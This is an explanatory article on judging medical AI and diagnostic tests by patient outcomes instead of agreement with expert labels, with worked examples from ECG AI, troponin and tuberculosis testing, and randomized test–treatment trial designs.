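# Judging AI by downstream outcomes instead of agreement with a reference label

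## What does it mean to judge a test or an AI by outcomes instead of labels?

Judging a medical test by outcomes means checking whether its results matched people's later health and whether having those results improved their health. Most evaluations only measure the percentage of results that match those of a method researchers already trust. Developers score medical AI the same way, usually against doctors' readings. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. The terms for distinguishing them come largely from diagnostic research, the branch of medicine that studies tests.

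### Agreement with a reference standard

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reports of accuracy studies, gives the standard definitions. A medical test is any method for collecting additional information about a patient's current or future health, such as a blood test, scan, physical examination or algorithm. The target condition is the disease or state that the test should detect. The reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether that condition is present, and only an error-free one would count as a gold standard. Sensitivity is the proportion of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the proportion of people without it who test negative.

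One example is the use of AI to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Doctors use ECGs to find, among other things, atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers that raises the risk of stroke. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* (Barboza, Ramirez-Teran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies, including a French one from 2024 in which an AI checked smartwatch tracings for atrial arrhythmias. The reference standard was an expert's reading of a conventional 12-lead ECG. The 390 pairs of results were as follows.

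| | Expert: arrhythmia present | Expert: arrhythmia absent |
|---|---|---|
| AI: present | 122 | 13 |
| AI: absent | 12 | 243 |
| Total | 134 | 256 |

Sensitivity is 122 out of 134, or 91%, and specificity is 243 out of 256, or 95%. Overall, the AI agreed with the expert 94% of the time. These figures all measure label agreement, which is how often a system's answer matches the reference standard. The overall figure is the least informative, because an AI that always answered "absent" would still match the expert on 256 of the 390 pairs, or 66%, without detecting any cases.

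In the US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), a new test's "accuracy" means only how far it agrees with the reference standard, which is the best available method. Opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators determine which method that is. When the comparison method does not qualify, the FDA recommends that manufacturers report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity. The arithmetic is the same, but the change of name matters because two tests can agree and both be wrong, and a disagreement does not show which of them erred. In the French table, 25 pairs disagree, and the scoring counts every one as an error by the AI.

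Expert labels can take a lot of work. *Deep Neural Networks for Automatic Atrial Fibrillation Detection Using Long-Term Ambulatory Electrocardiography* (Sedha, Lipponen and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI on 1,039 recordings from a Finnish hospital, each lasting 24 to 48 hours. Researchers had first checked and corrected the rhythm labels second by second. The AI flagged all 142 recordings that contained atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm, and wrongly flagged 11 of the other 897. *A Deep Neural Network for Interpreting Wearable Electrocardiogram Data in Atrial Fibrillation* (Rantula, Lipponen and colleagues, 2026) used one experienced physician's annotations to score an AI that read recordings from a chest-strap device.

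However careful the annotation, there is something circular in grading an AI's reading of an ECG by an expert's reading of an ECG. Barboza and colleagues point out that such a study measures agreement with expert reading, and that an algorithm can do well on it while adding nothing to the detection of disease. Some researchers therefore turn to an independent method. Several of the studies in their review scored an AI's detection of a weakly pumping heart against ultrasound of the heart itself. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram to distinguish cavotricuspid isthmus dependence from other atrial tachycardia* took its labels from an invasive electrical study of the heart, on the ground that a network graded on human readings can at best match human experts. (Showing that an AI has surpassed its graders takes evidence from outside their readings.)

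Agreement with even a very good label doesn't establish how a test will perform in use. Bossuyt and colleagues stress that sensitivity and specificity vary with the patients and with how the reference standard is defined. If both stayed constant, the chance that an alarm is correct would still depend on how common the condition is among the people tested. About 14% of the Finnish recordings contained the arrhythmia, and 142 of 153 alarms were correct. Among 1,000 people of whom only 1% have it, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 10 true alarms and 12 false ones.

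### Six levels of evidence

Accuracy is an early link in a longer chain, and the best-known description of it comes from radiology. *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) sorted imaging studies into six levels. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) used a version adapted to AI software, and the measures in the right-hand column come from that version.

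| Level | What a study at this level examines | Typical measures for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical | Whether the images or the software are sound | Reproducibility, error rate |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Whether the answers match a reference standard | Stand-alone sensitivity and specificity |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Whether the answers change a doctor's judgment | Radiologists' performance with and without the AI |
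| 4. Treatment decisions | Whether care changes as a result | Effect on treatment or follow-up examinations |
| 5. Patient outcomes | Whether patients' health changes | Quality of life, illness, survival |
| 6. Society | Whether the benefit justifies the cost | Cost per year of life, adjusted for its quality |

In Fryback and Thornbury's hierarchy, agreement with labels is level 2 and benefit to patients is level 5. Suppose an AI finds atrial fibrillation in a tracing. The patient benefits only if a doctor believes the finding and prescribes an anticoagulant (a drug that prevents clots), and the drug prevents a stroke that would otherwise have happened. Fryback and Thornbury held that success at each lower level is logically necessary for success higher up, but not sufficient. That seems right for a test's real accuracy. It is less safe for measured accuracy, because a test that is more accurate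 than a flawed reference standard would be marked wrong at level 2 when it correctly disagreed with that standard.

Published research on medical AI is mostly at the low levels of this ladder. Antonissen and colleagues examined 173 radiology AI products certified for sale in Europe as of March 2023. Of the 421 papers they added to an earlier review, 57% reported diagnostic accuracy and about 24% reported anything at level 3 or above. Of the products, 34% had no peer-reviewed evidence and 31% had some at the higher levels. Those levels include studies of whether radiologists read better with the software, so at most 31% of the products had evidence about patients' health. Cost explains part of the pattern. Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson (2012) observe in *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* that accuracy studies are simple, relatively cheap, and a reasonable way to decide whether a new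 test deserves further study.

### Two ways of using outcomes

"Judging by outcomes" can mean replacing the expert's label with what later happened to the patient, or finding out whether the system changed what happened.

In the first sense, researchers still score predictions against an answer key, but the key comes from downstream outcomes, such as death within a month, a stroke, a return to hospital, or reported pain. These are outcome-anchored labels. *Towards artificial intelligence-based learning health system for population-level mortality prediction using electrocardiograms* linked 1.6 million ECGs from 244,077 patients in Alberta, Canada, to administrative health records and trained an AI to predict death. The score did not depend on any cardiologist's opinion of the ECG. The AI reached an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.843 for death within 30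 days and 0.812 for death within one year. AUROC is the probability that the AI gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. *AI-ECG-derived biological age as a predictor of mortality in cardiovascular and acute* (2025) applied the same kind of check to a heart "age" that an AI had estimated from the first ECGs of 48,950 patients.

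In the second sense, called impact evaluation, researchers compare what happens with the system and without it. Mol, Lijmer and colleagues (2003), in *Characteristics of good diagnostic studies*, wrote that whether an ordinary test makes patients better off depends on how doctors use the result to start, stop or change treatment, and that a study comparing whole strategies of testing and treating does not need sensitivity or specificity. The most dependable version is a randomized trial, which assigns patients or their doctors to the strategies by chance. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes such a trial, with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients. The system sent physicians an AI report and a warning when a tracing suggested a high risk of death. The researchers looked at deaths, so they were testing the warning together with everything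 physicians did about it.

A system can pass the first kind of evaluation and fail the second. Take an ECG model like the Alberta one and some invented figures. A hospital admits 1,000 patients, of whom 76 would die within 30 days under its present care (the 7.6% death rate of the Alberta evaluation group). The AI flags 200 patients, and 50 of the 76 are among them. Scored on deaths, it has a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 84%, roughly what an AUROC of 0.84 allows. Now the hospital switches on the alerts, and doctors respond to each flag with extra tests and treatment. Let *r* be the fraction of the 50 deaths that this response prevents, and let *h* be the fraction of the 150 flagged survivors whom it kills, through a complication of an unneeded procedure, say. Then

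deaths prevented = 50*r* − 150*h*.

If the response saves one in ten and harms nobody, five fewer people die. If the doctors already knew which patients were gravely ill, or cannot help them, *r* is zero and there is no benefit. If *r* is one in ten but the extra procedures kill 4% of the patients who did not need them, five people are saved and six are killed. The score on the original records is the same in all three cases because those records contain neither *r* nor *h*.

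Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) reached the general result in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, using theory, simulations and data from the design of a hospital early-warning system. They found that without data on what the intervention does, an evaluation of a model that triggers interventions fails to estimate a meaningful quantity, relies on strong assumptions, or gives only a best-case bound. In the invented hospital, that bound is 50 lives saved, which would require every flagged death to be preventable and every unneeded treatment to be harmless.

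The AI's past accuracy fails to carry over because it predicted deaths under the care that patients were then receiving. *From algorithms to action* (2022) notes that the usual guidelines for building such models make their predictions dependable as long as treatment policy does not change, and a hospital that installs alerts is trying to change it. A doctor choosing a treatment needs a "prediction under intervention", an estimate of how the patient would fare with and without the treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) likewise treats the use of a prediction model as an intervention, with effects on patients that a validation study does not determine. The same point applies outside medicine. In an example from *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023), a forecast that a pupil will do badly at school does not raise the pupil's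 marks unless somebody follows it with tutoring or money. Sau, Pastika and colleagues (2024) raised this as a practical problem for ECG models in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for mortality and cardiovascular risk estimation*, where they listed the lack of anything to act on for the individual patient as one shortcoming of existing predictions.

An outcome-anchored score belongs near the bottom of the six levels, with other measures of accuracy, because it measures the quality of the system's answers, even though its labels are deaths and strokes. Only an impact evaluation can reach level 5. A system can pass an impact evaluation without first doing well on an outcome-anchored score. For example, an AI that detects atrial fibrillation makes no forecast, and its developers may have scored it only against expert labels, but it could still prevent strokes if it found untreated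 patients whom a drug would protect.

### Which outcomes count

An impact evaluation can measure patient-important outcomes or surrogate outcomes. Patient-important outcomes are those that people care about directly, such as death, complications, pain or quality of life. Surrogate outcomes stand in for them, usually because they occur sooner or more often. Examples include the number of cancers that a screening programme detects and the number of people in whom an AI finds atrial fibrillation.

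Counting diagnoses, the second surrogate, is reasonable because anticoagulants can prevent at least two-thirds of the strokes related to atrial fibrillation if doctors diagnose it early enough, according to Rantula and colleagues. But detection leads to new treatment in only some patients. Doctors typically start the drug only when a patient has further risk factors for stroke, and some patients already take it. Of the 97 Finnish recordings with atrial fibrillation or flutter for which Sedha and colleagues had medication data, 50 came from patients on oral anticoagulants. A correct alarm cannot start treatment in patients who are already receiving it, though it might still be useful in other ways. Counting new anticoagulant prescriptions instead of diagnoses would move the surrogate to level 4, closer to patient outcomes, but would still leave out strokes and the bleeding that these drugs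 can cause.

A surrogate can also improve without any benefit to patients. Rodger and colleagues discuss tests for blood clots in the leg, some of which are small calf clots with no clinical significance. A testing strategy that detects more of these will look better on the number of clots found, but it won't help patients and may lead to treatment they don't need. To reveal this, a study has to follow patients and record the events that treatment is supposed to prevent.

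Patient-important outcomes also put different kinds of tests on a common scale. Rodger and colleagues imagine a health minister who can fund either a new clot detector or scanners for the early detection of lung cancer. The minister would learn almost nothing from comparing one test's sensitivity for clots with the other's sensitivity for tumours, but could compare deaths with and without each test.

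## Why can a more accurate test leave patients no better off?

A more accurate test helps patients only if its extra correct results lead to better treatment and the treatment works. If doctors would have treated the same people anyway, or have no effective treatment, as many patients die as before. Deaths can also rise, because a test that finds more disease often produces more false alarms. This section assumes for now that the reference standard is always right, so a test's measured sensitivity and specificity are its true ones.

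### From the test to the outcome

In *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests* (2012), Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues divided a patient's path into five steps: staff carry out the test, a doctor considers the result, the doctor combines it with other evidence to reach a diagnosis, the doctor chooses a treatment, and the patient receives it. They based the framework on a large set of published test–treatment trials, which compare testing strategies by patients' outcomes after treatment.

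In one example, every step worked. With fluorescence cystoscopy, in which tumours glow under a special light, doctors found and treated substantially more early bladder cancer than with ordinary white light. The cancer then came back significantly less often.

A test can fail to help patients because it gives no clear result. Doctors referred patients with sudden chest pain for coronary angiography (an invasive X-ray examination of the heart's arteries) more often after an exercise ECG than after a stress echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart under strain). The exercise ECG more often gave no clear result, sometimes because the patient could not safely take it. Sensitivity and specificity calculated only from the clear results would not reveal this problem.

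A more accurate test may also fail to help patients because doctors don't act on its results. In a trial of positron emission tomography (PET) in lung cancer, the scans correctly identified patients whose cancer had spread to the centre of the chest and whom surgery could not cure. But just as many patients had their chests opened, because surgeons still preferred to confirm the scan with the usual operation. The researchers had recorded doctors' decisions as well as outcomes, so they could trace the failure to the treatment plan rather than the scan. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* (Staub, Lord and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar result in a trial of scans for low back pain, where the scans made doctors more confident of the diagnosis but did not change the treatment plans.

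A more accurate test may not help patients if their doctors have no effective treatment to offer. *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* gives the extreme example of a test that is 99% accurate for a disease with no effective treatment. When there is a treatment, the patient also has to accept it, and Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues note that an unpleasant experience of testing can put people off later tests and treatment.

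Few trials have shown that a better diagnostic strategy saves lives. *Systematic survey of randomized trials evaluating the impact of alternative diagnostic strategies* (El Dib, Tikkinen and colleagues, 2017) covers 103 randomized trials. Of the 41 that reported deaths, only one found a statistically significant difference. The other 40 should not be counted as failures of the tests, because by the reviewers' calculation only two were large enough to reliably detect a 25% reduction in deaths.

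### What each changed result is worth

*Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* (Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2021) expresses the effect of replacing one test with another as a sum over eight combinations, defined by whether the patient has the disease and whether each test is positive or negative. In four of these combinations the tests agree, so the doctor gives the same treatment whichever test the hospital uses. The expected outcome is then the same, and these combinations add nothing to the difference between the tests. This holds even when both tests are wrong, since a patient whose cancer both tests miss goes untreated either way.

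The other four are discordant results, in which the two tests give different answers. Each is a move from one kind of result to another, and the expected difference in outcome is

Δ = P(FN→TP) × Δ(FN→TP) + P(TP→FN) × Δ(TP→FN) + P(FP→TN) × Δ(FP→TN) + P(TN→FP) × Δ(TN→FP).

Here TP and FP are true and false positives, and TN and FN are true and false negatives. P(FN→TP) is the proportion of all patients whom the old test misses and the new one catches, and Δ(FN→TP) is the average change in outcome for such a patient. The other terms are defined in the same way. The formula multiplies the proportion of patients with each change in test result by the average change in outcome for those patients, then adds up the results.

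Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 patients have a disease. A new test raises sensitivity from 80% to 90%, so doctors find 9,000 cases instead of 8,000. Treatment cuts the risk of death from 30% to 20%. Among the 1,000 extra patients treated, 200 die instead of 300, so the new test averts 100 deaths.

Suppose that specificity also falls by five percentage points. Another 4,500 of the 90,000 patients without the disease then get a false alarm. If needless treatment kills 2% of them, 90 more people die.

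| Change in the result | Patients affected | Effect on each patient's risk of death | Effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed case is now found | 1,000 | 10 points lower | 100 fewer |
| Healthy patient now gets a false alarm | 4,500 | 2 points higher | 90 more |
| Total | 5,500 | | 10 fewer |

Whether the new test is "more accurate" depends on the measure of accuracy. If specificity fell from 95% to 90%, the sum of sensitivity and specificity rose from 175 to 180 percentage points, but the proportion of patients classified correctly fell from 93.5% to 90%. Neither figure gives the change in deaths, because both ignore how much a missed case or a false alarm harms the patient.

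Whether the new test saves lives overall also depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested. If only 5% of the 100,000 have the disease, the new test finds 500 more cases and averts 50 deaths. It also raises 4,750 more false alarms, which cause 95 deaths, so 45 more people die than with the old test. With these figures, the new test saves lives overall only where more than about one patient in 11 has the disease. Patients at a hospital clinic might therefore benefit from a test that would do harm in general practice, where fewer of the people tested are ill.

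Filling in the formula for a real test is harder. Accuracy studies that give both tests to the same patients can supply the four proportions. The worth of each change would have to come from outcome studies of patients whose two test results disagree, and Hot and colleagues find it hard to imagine finding such data. They suggest asking clinicians for estimates, and they think two values will usually be enough, assuming that losing a correct result harms a patient as much as gaining one helps.

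That assumption allows the example to use a net figure of 1,000 extra cases. A new test may find 1,300 cases that the old one missed and miss 300 that the old one found. If the newly found cases are mild, and treatment lowers each patient's risk of death by five percentage points, it prevents 65 deaths. If the newly missed cases are severe, and treatment would have lowered each patient's risk by 25 points, missing them leads to 75 deaths. Sensitivity still rises by ten points, but ten more patients die. Hot and colleagues call the symmetry "rather safe", which seems reasonable for two versions of the same blood test but less so for tests that detect different features of a disease.

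### Effects that bypass accuracy

Patients on whom the tests agree drop out of the formula only if the same result always leads to the same care. That isn't true when one test is quicker, safer or more convincing than the other. *Test-treatment RCTs are sheep in wolves' clothing* (Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks, 2015) lists three ways besides accuracy that a test can improve or worsen health: direct effects of the procedure, the timing of care, and the perceptions of patients and clinicians.

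Some test procedures injure patients. To find out whether early breast cancer has spread, surgeons can clear the lymph nodes from the armpit or remove only the sentinel nodes, which the cancer would reach first. The smaller operation causes much less swelling and numbness in the arm. A test procedure can also have unintended benefits. To check whether an infertile woman's fallopian tubes are open, doctors inject a contrast fluid that shows up on X-rays. Hot and colleagues cite a trial in which an oil-based fluid benefited the women more than a water-based one.

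A test's direct effects matter because they affect everyone who takes it. In the example above, better sensitivity changed the treatment of 1% of the patients and averted 100 deaths. If the new procedure killed one patient in 1,000, it would cause 100 deaths among the 100,000 patients and cancel that benefit, even if specificity did not fall.

A faster test can help patients even when its result is the same as the slower test's. In a trial among patients who had caught pneumonia on a ventilator, a rapid test of which antibiotics would work gave results 2.8 days sooner on average than the standard test. Patients who had the rapid test spent fewer days with fever and fewer on the ventilator. In another trial, bedside ultrasound for injured patients cut the average time to surgery from 166 minutes to 57, and Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks attribute the fall in serious complications largely to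 the shorter wait. But a faster test doesn't speed up treatment if doctors still wait for the slower one. When laboratories added a genetic test to the usual analysis of swabs from patients with chest infections, treatment began no sooner, because doctors did not want to rely on the new test alone and waited for the bacterial results.

Test results can also change how people behave or feel. *Effectiveness of a structured motivational intervention including smoking cessation advice* describes a 2008 trial by Parkes and colleagues in which 561 smokers had the same breathing test. The researchers told one group their "lung age" and compared it with their real age. A year later, 13.6% of that group had stopped smoking, against 6.4% of the others. The test was equally accurate in both groups, so the difference came from how the researchers explained the result. The effect may not be general, because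 *Spirometry to increase smoking cessation rate*, a systematic review, found that feedback from breathing tests raised quitting in only two of seven trials, both of which used lung age.

The evidence is mixed on how imaging affects the way patients with back pain perceive their health. Patients in one trial reported more pain and poorer health after an X-ray than after a consultation alone, possibly because harmless abnormalities on the film gave them a reason to feel ill. But Staub and colleagues cite research in which patients did slightly better after imaging, apparently because it reassured them.

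### What must hold for accuracy to become benefit

A test meant to help by finding more cases can do so only if an effective treatment exists, the result changes what the doctor does, and the newly found patients respond to treatment like the patients doctors could already find. The benefit must also outweigh the harm to people with false alarms.

A more accurate test can leave patients no better off if its results change few decisions, as happened with tuberculosis. For decades doctors relied on smear microscopy, in which a technician looks for the bacteria in sputum, but this method misses many cases. Xpert MTB/RIF, an automated test that detects the bacteria's genetic material, is more sensitive. An earlier model had forecast that an accurate, widely available rapid test would prevent about 200,000 tuberculosis deaths a year.

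*Effect of Xpert MTB/RIF on clinical outcomes in routine care settings* (Di Tanna, Khaki and colleagues, 2019) pooled patient data from five randomized trials in Africa and Brazil. In the three trials with data on deaths at six months, 4.5% of the Xpert group and 5.3% of the microscopy group had died. The odds of death were 12% lower with Xpert, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 32% lower to 14% higher. Patients in the Xpert group were no more likely to receive treatment and did not start it significantly sooner.

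One likely reason is that doctors were already treating many patients for tuberculosis based on symptoms, without a positive test. If doctors in the invented example had already been treating 600 of the 1,000 missed cases, the more sensitive test would change care for only 400 people and avert 40 deaths instead of 100. *Impact of Xpert MTB/RIF Testing on Tuberculosis Management and Outcomes* reports the same pattern among hospital patients in Uganda, where Xpert detected tuberculosis sooner but treatment began no earlier and two-month mortality did not improve.

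Xpert may still benefit people with HIV, who are at higher risk. In a secondary analysis, Di Tanna and colleagues found a 24% lower rate of death in this group. A later Cochrane review by Haraka, Kakolwa and colleagues, *Impact of the diagnostic test Xpert MTB/RIF on patient outcomes for tuberculosis*, also concluded that the test probably reduces deaths among people with HIV.

The assumption that new cases respond like old ones is harder to check. Staub and colleagues warn that the extra cases probably represent a different range of disease, and they split the assumption into two parts: the new patients' risk must be high enough to justify treatment, and the relative benefit seen in earlier trials must apply to them. In the invented example, treatment cuts the risk of death by a third. If the newly found patients have a 9% risk of dying instead of 30%, the same relative benefit lowers it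 to 6% and averts 30 deaths instead of 100. False alarms still cause 90 deaths, so the new test leads to 60 more deaths than the old one. In the extreme case, called overdiagnosis, the disease would never have harmed the patient, so treatment can only do harm.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the breast finds tumours that conventional imaging misses, and surgeons often remove more tissue as a result. Staub and colleagues wrote in 2012 that nobody could be sure whether the larger operations helped patients. They would first want evidence that women with these additional tumours face a higher risk of recurrence than women with negative scans, and that more surgery works equally well whatever the extent of the disease. Where doubt remained, they recommended randomized trials of the treatment.

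A Scottish trial of a blood test for heart attacks shows several of these conditions failing at once. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin, and a high-sensitivity test can detect smaller amounts of it than the older test. *High-sensitivity troponin in the evaluation of patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome* (Shah, Anand and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial, which followed 48,282 patients at ten hospitals. Laboratories ran both tests on every patient's blood, but doctors saw only the older test's result until their hospital switched to the new one. The researchers could therefore identify the patients whom only the new test flagged, both before and after doctors could see its results.

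There were 1,771 such patients, just under 4% of the total. Within a year, 15% of those whose doctors had not seen the new result had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease, compared with 12% of those whose doctors had seen it. After adjusting for differences between hospitals and patients, the researchers found no sign of benefit. The odds of either outcome were 1.10 times as high with the new test (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.61).

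Shah and colleagues offer several explanations. Only a third of the newly flagged patients had a type 1 heart attack, the kind for which trials had established treatments. Many were already known to have heart disease and were taking preventive drugs. As a result, only about one in ten received an extra drug or an angiogram because of the new test. Patients with no sign of heart damage did go home sooner, after a median of four hours instead of seven, perhaps because doctors trusted a negative result from the new test more than one from the old. The formula would leave out that benefit, since the old test had cleared these patients too.

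The results were better after five years. Lee, Doudesis and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of a high sensitivity cardiac troponin I assay*, found that among the newly flagged patients, 63% of those whose doctors had not seen the new result had died or had another heart attack, compared with 54% of those whose doctors had. After adjustment, the rate was 18% lower when doctors saw the result. Across all 48,282 patients it was only 3% lower, and the confidence interval included no difference, as we would expect if only the few patients whose classification changed had benefited.

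Extra years of preventive treatment could explain a benefit that did not appear after one year. But the analysis was observational, and the unadjusted rate also fell, from 21% to 19%, among patients whom neither test flagged, so other things had probably changed between the two periods. The improvement was also clearest in patients whose heart damage did not come from a heart attack. They received no more of the standard heart-attack treatments after the switch than before it, so it is unclear how the test could have helped them.

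## How does a randomized test–treatment trial work?

The idea of randomly assigning patients to tests came from drug trials. In the 1970s, researchers were randomly assigning women in labour to either electronic monitoring of the baby's heart rate or a nurse who listened to it at intervals. Guyatt and colleagues argued in 1986 that showing a benefit from a new test often requires such a trial. In 2012, Rodger and colleagues thought that the medical community had largely ignored this argument.

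Bossuyt, Lijmer and Mol (2000) pointed out in *Randomised comparisons of medical tests* that patients whose two test results agree would get the same treatment either way, so including them adds to the cost of a trial but shows almost nothing about which test is better. They suggested giving both tests to everyone and randomizing only the patients whose results differ. Researchers now have three main designs to choose from.

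### Assigning each patient to one test

In a two-arm trial, researchers recruit patients who need a test and randomly assign each of them to test A or test B. The doctor sees the result and uses it to decide on treatment. Researchers may give doctors a fixed rule for treating each result or, as Hot and colleagues note, only ask them to take the result into account. The researchers then count deaths, complications or other outcomes among everyone assigned to each test.

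One such trial compared two tests for people who have trouble swallowing, which can cause them to inhale food and develop pneumonia. Researchers assigned 126 outpatients to an X-ray examination with barium or to an examination with a flexible endoscope, which also tested sensation in the throat. Doctors used the test results to help decide who needed a feeding tube through the wall of the abdomen and who could manage with changes to their diet and swallowing habits. Pneumonia developed in 14 of the 76 patients who had the X-ray (18.4%) and in 6 of the 50 who had the endoscopy (12%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

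A two-arm trial captures all the consequences of choosing a test, including injuries from the procedure, delays and the effect of the result on the patient's behaviour. It also includes people whose test failed or gave no clear answer, whom accuracy studies often leave out. When a test carries a serious risk, such as heavy bleeding or a high dose of radiation, a two-arm trial may be the only ethical design, because the other two designs give every patient both tests.

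But a two-arm trial cannot identify the patients for whom the choice of test mattered, because each patient gets only one of the two tests. A man who had the X-ray and then caught pneumonia might have received the same care after an endoscopy.

### Randomizing only patients whose results disagree

Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers*, proposed the name "randomised discordance trial" for a design that Bossuyt, Lijmer and Mol had suggested. Every patient has both tests. If the results agree, the doctor acts on them as usual. If they disagree, the doctor follows one chosen at random. The researchers then compare outcomes only among patients whose results disagreed.

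The FOAM study used this design to compare ultrasound with a foam and X-rays with a contrast fluid as ways of checking whether an infertile woman's fallopian tubes are open. It planned to enrol 1,163 women and give each of them both tests. When the two results disagreed, one test was chosen at random to guide the woman's care. Depending on that test's result, she had either an operation to inspect the tubes with a camera or a plan based on a statistical model of her fertility. The main outcome was a pregnancy within 12 months that led to a live birth.

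A discordance trial can treat the two directions of disagreement separately. Unlike a two-arm trial, it could show that doctors should follow a new test when it clears a patient whom the old test flagged, but not when it flags a patient whom the old test cleared.

This design does not measure the effects of the procedures themselves. Every woman in FOAM had both tests, so if the foam hurt less than the contrast fluid, or the fluid improved fertility, both randomized groups would have been affected equally. The tests must also not interfere with each other, and both results must arrive at about the same time.

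Rodger and colleagues have further objections. Doctors know that a randomized patient's results conflict, and this may change how they treat the patient. Patients and staff may be reluctant to let chance decide which result to follow, which would hamper recruitment. And patients with conflicting results may differ from other patients, so the findings may not apply to them. The last objection seems weaker than the others, since patients with conflicting results are the only ones whose treatment would change if a hospital replaced one test with the other. Reluctance to take part is harder to dismiss, because a doctor who trusts the new test won't want to leave a positive result untreated, and should not be asked to unless there is real doubt about which result is right.

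Hooper and colleagues suggest randomizing patients to a testing strategy before either test takes place. Doctors then cannot steer a patient out of the trial after seeing the test results. With a suitable analysis, the estimate is as precise as it would have been if patients were randomized later.

### Testing everyone but disclosing one result

In a random-disclosure trial, every patient has both tests, but the doctor sees only one result, chosen at random. Researchers can compare all patients in the two groups, as in a two-arm trial, or only those whose results disagreed, as in a discordance trial. The doctors do not know which patients had conflicting results.

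In a simpler version, every patient has the same test, but clinicians see the result for only some of them. In one trial that Hot and colleagues describe, 150 pregnant women whose babies seemed to be growing too slowly had a Doppler ultrasound scan to measure blood flow in the umbilical artery. For half the women, clinicians saw the result, and the researchers strongly urged them not to admit a woman to hospital for her baby's slow growth if the blood flow was normal. For the other half, clinicians did not see the result and gave standard care. The researchers compared hospital costs, the babies' health around birth and their later development. A trial like this measures the value of adding a test to usual care, but doesn't show whether another test would have been better.

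Random disclosure also works on a large scale. *The cerebroplacental ratio* describes a trial in which Rial-Crestelo and colleagues measured this ratio in 11,214 pregnant women at nine hospitals. The ratio compares blood flow in the baby's brain with flow in the umbilical cord. The researchers randomized whether clinicians could see it when they planned the birth.

Random disclosure misses any benefit or injury from the procedures themselves, because all patients go through the same ones. Comparing whole groups does pick up differences in how doctors react to a result, such as discharging patients earlier after a negative result from a test they trust more.

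### Why the trials must be large

A trial needs enough patients to distinguish a real effect from chance. Suppose that a proportion *p*₁ of patients die with the old test and *p*₂ with the new one, and let *p̄* be the average of the two. Elzner, Pepić and colleagues (2025), in *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate*, use the standard formula for the number of patients in each arm:

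*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which limits the chance of a false positive to one in 20 when there is no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size if it exists. The denominator is the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients.

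In the invented example from the previous section, finding 1,000 extra cases among 100,000 patients prevented 100 deaths, because treatment cut those patients' risk of death from 30% to 20%. So if 5.0% of all patients die with the old test, 4.9% die with the new one. The two ways of running the trial compare as follows.

| | Two-arm trial | Discordance trial |
|---|---|---|
| Death rates compared | 5.0% and 4.9% | 30% and 20% |
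| Patients needed in each arm | About 738,000 | About 293 |
| Patients randomized | About 1.48 million | About 590 |
| Patients tested | About 1.48 million | About 59,000 |

The discordance trial tests one twenty-fifth as many people as the two-arm trial, although each person has two tests. About 59,000 patients could also be enough for a random-disclosure trial if its main analysis covered only those with discordant results. To compare the whole groups, it would need as many patients as the two-arm trial.

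These figures rest on generous assumptions. Exactly 1% of patients have discordant results, and all of them are true cases that the old test missed, so the new test raises no extra false alarms. Doctors always act on the result, and no patients drop out. The researchers also know both death rates in advance, which in practice they would have to guess.

The advantage is usually smaller. Hooper and colleagues give a published example in which a discordance trial would need just over a quarter as many patients as a two-arm trial. Elzner and colleagues calculated the size of a hypothetical successor to FOAM, designed to show that one test led to more births than the other. They assumed that the tests would disagree for 8.4% of women, and that the success rates among those women would be 58% and 48%. The trial would need 780 women with discordant results, and researchers would have to test 9,286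 to find them.

Given the two tests' accuracy, 8.4% is the lowest possible rate of disagreement. In the researchers' simulations, trials needed on average about three times as many discordant patients when the tests disagreed more often. This is because each test is right in some of the extra disputed cases, which shrinks the difference between following one test and following the other.

Crowther (2022), a trial in New Zealand, shows the dilution in real patients. Doctors diagnose diabetes in pregnancy by measuring blood sugar after a sweet drink, but they disagree about how high a level should count. The trial randomly assigned 4,061 women to a lower or a higher threshold. All the women took the same test, so the trial in effect randomized which of two readings of the result was disclosed. The lower threshold led to a diagnosis in 15.3% of women and the higher one in 6.1%. Yet the main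 outcome, a baby unusually large for its gestational age, occurred in 8.8% of births in the lower-threshold group and 8.9% in the other.

Only 373 of the women had a result between the thresholds, so their diagnosis depended on their group. Among these women, medwireNews (2022) reports that 6.2% had large babies with treatment and 18.0% without, or about 12 of 195 and 32 of 178. If treatment had prevented all 32, the rate of large babies across the whole group would have fallen by only about 1.6 percentage points. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall of 2.9 points.

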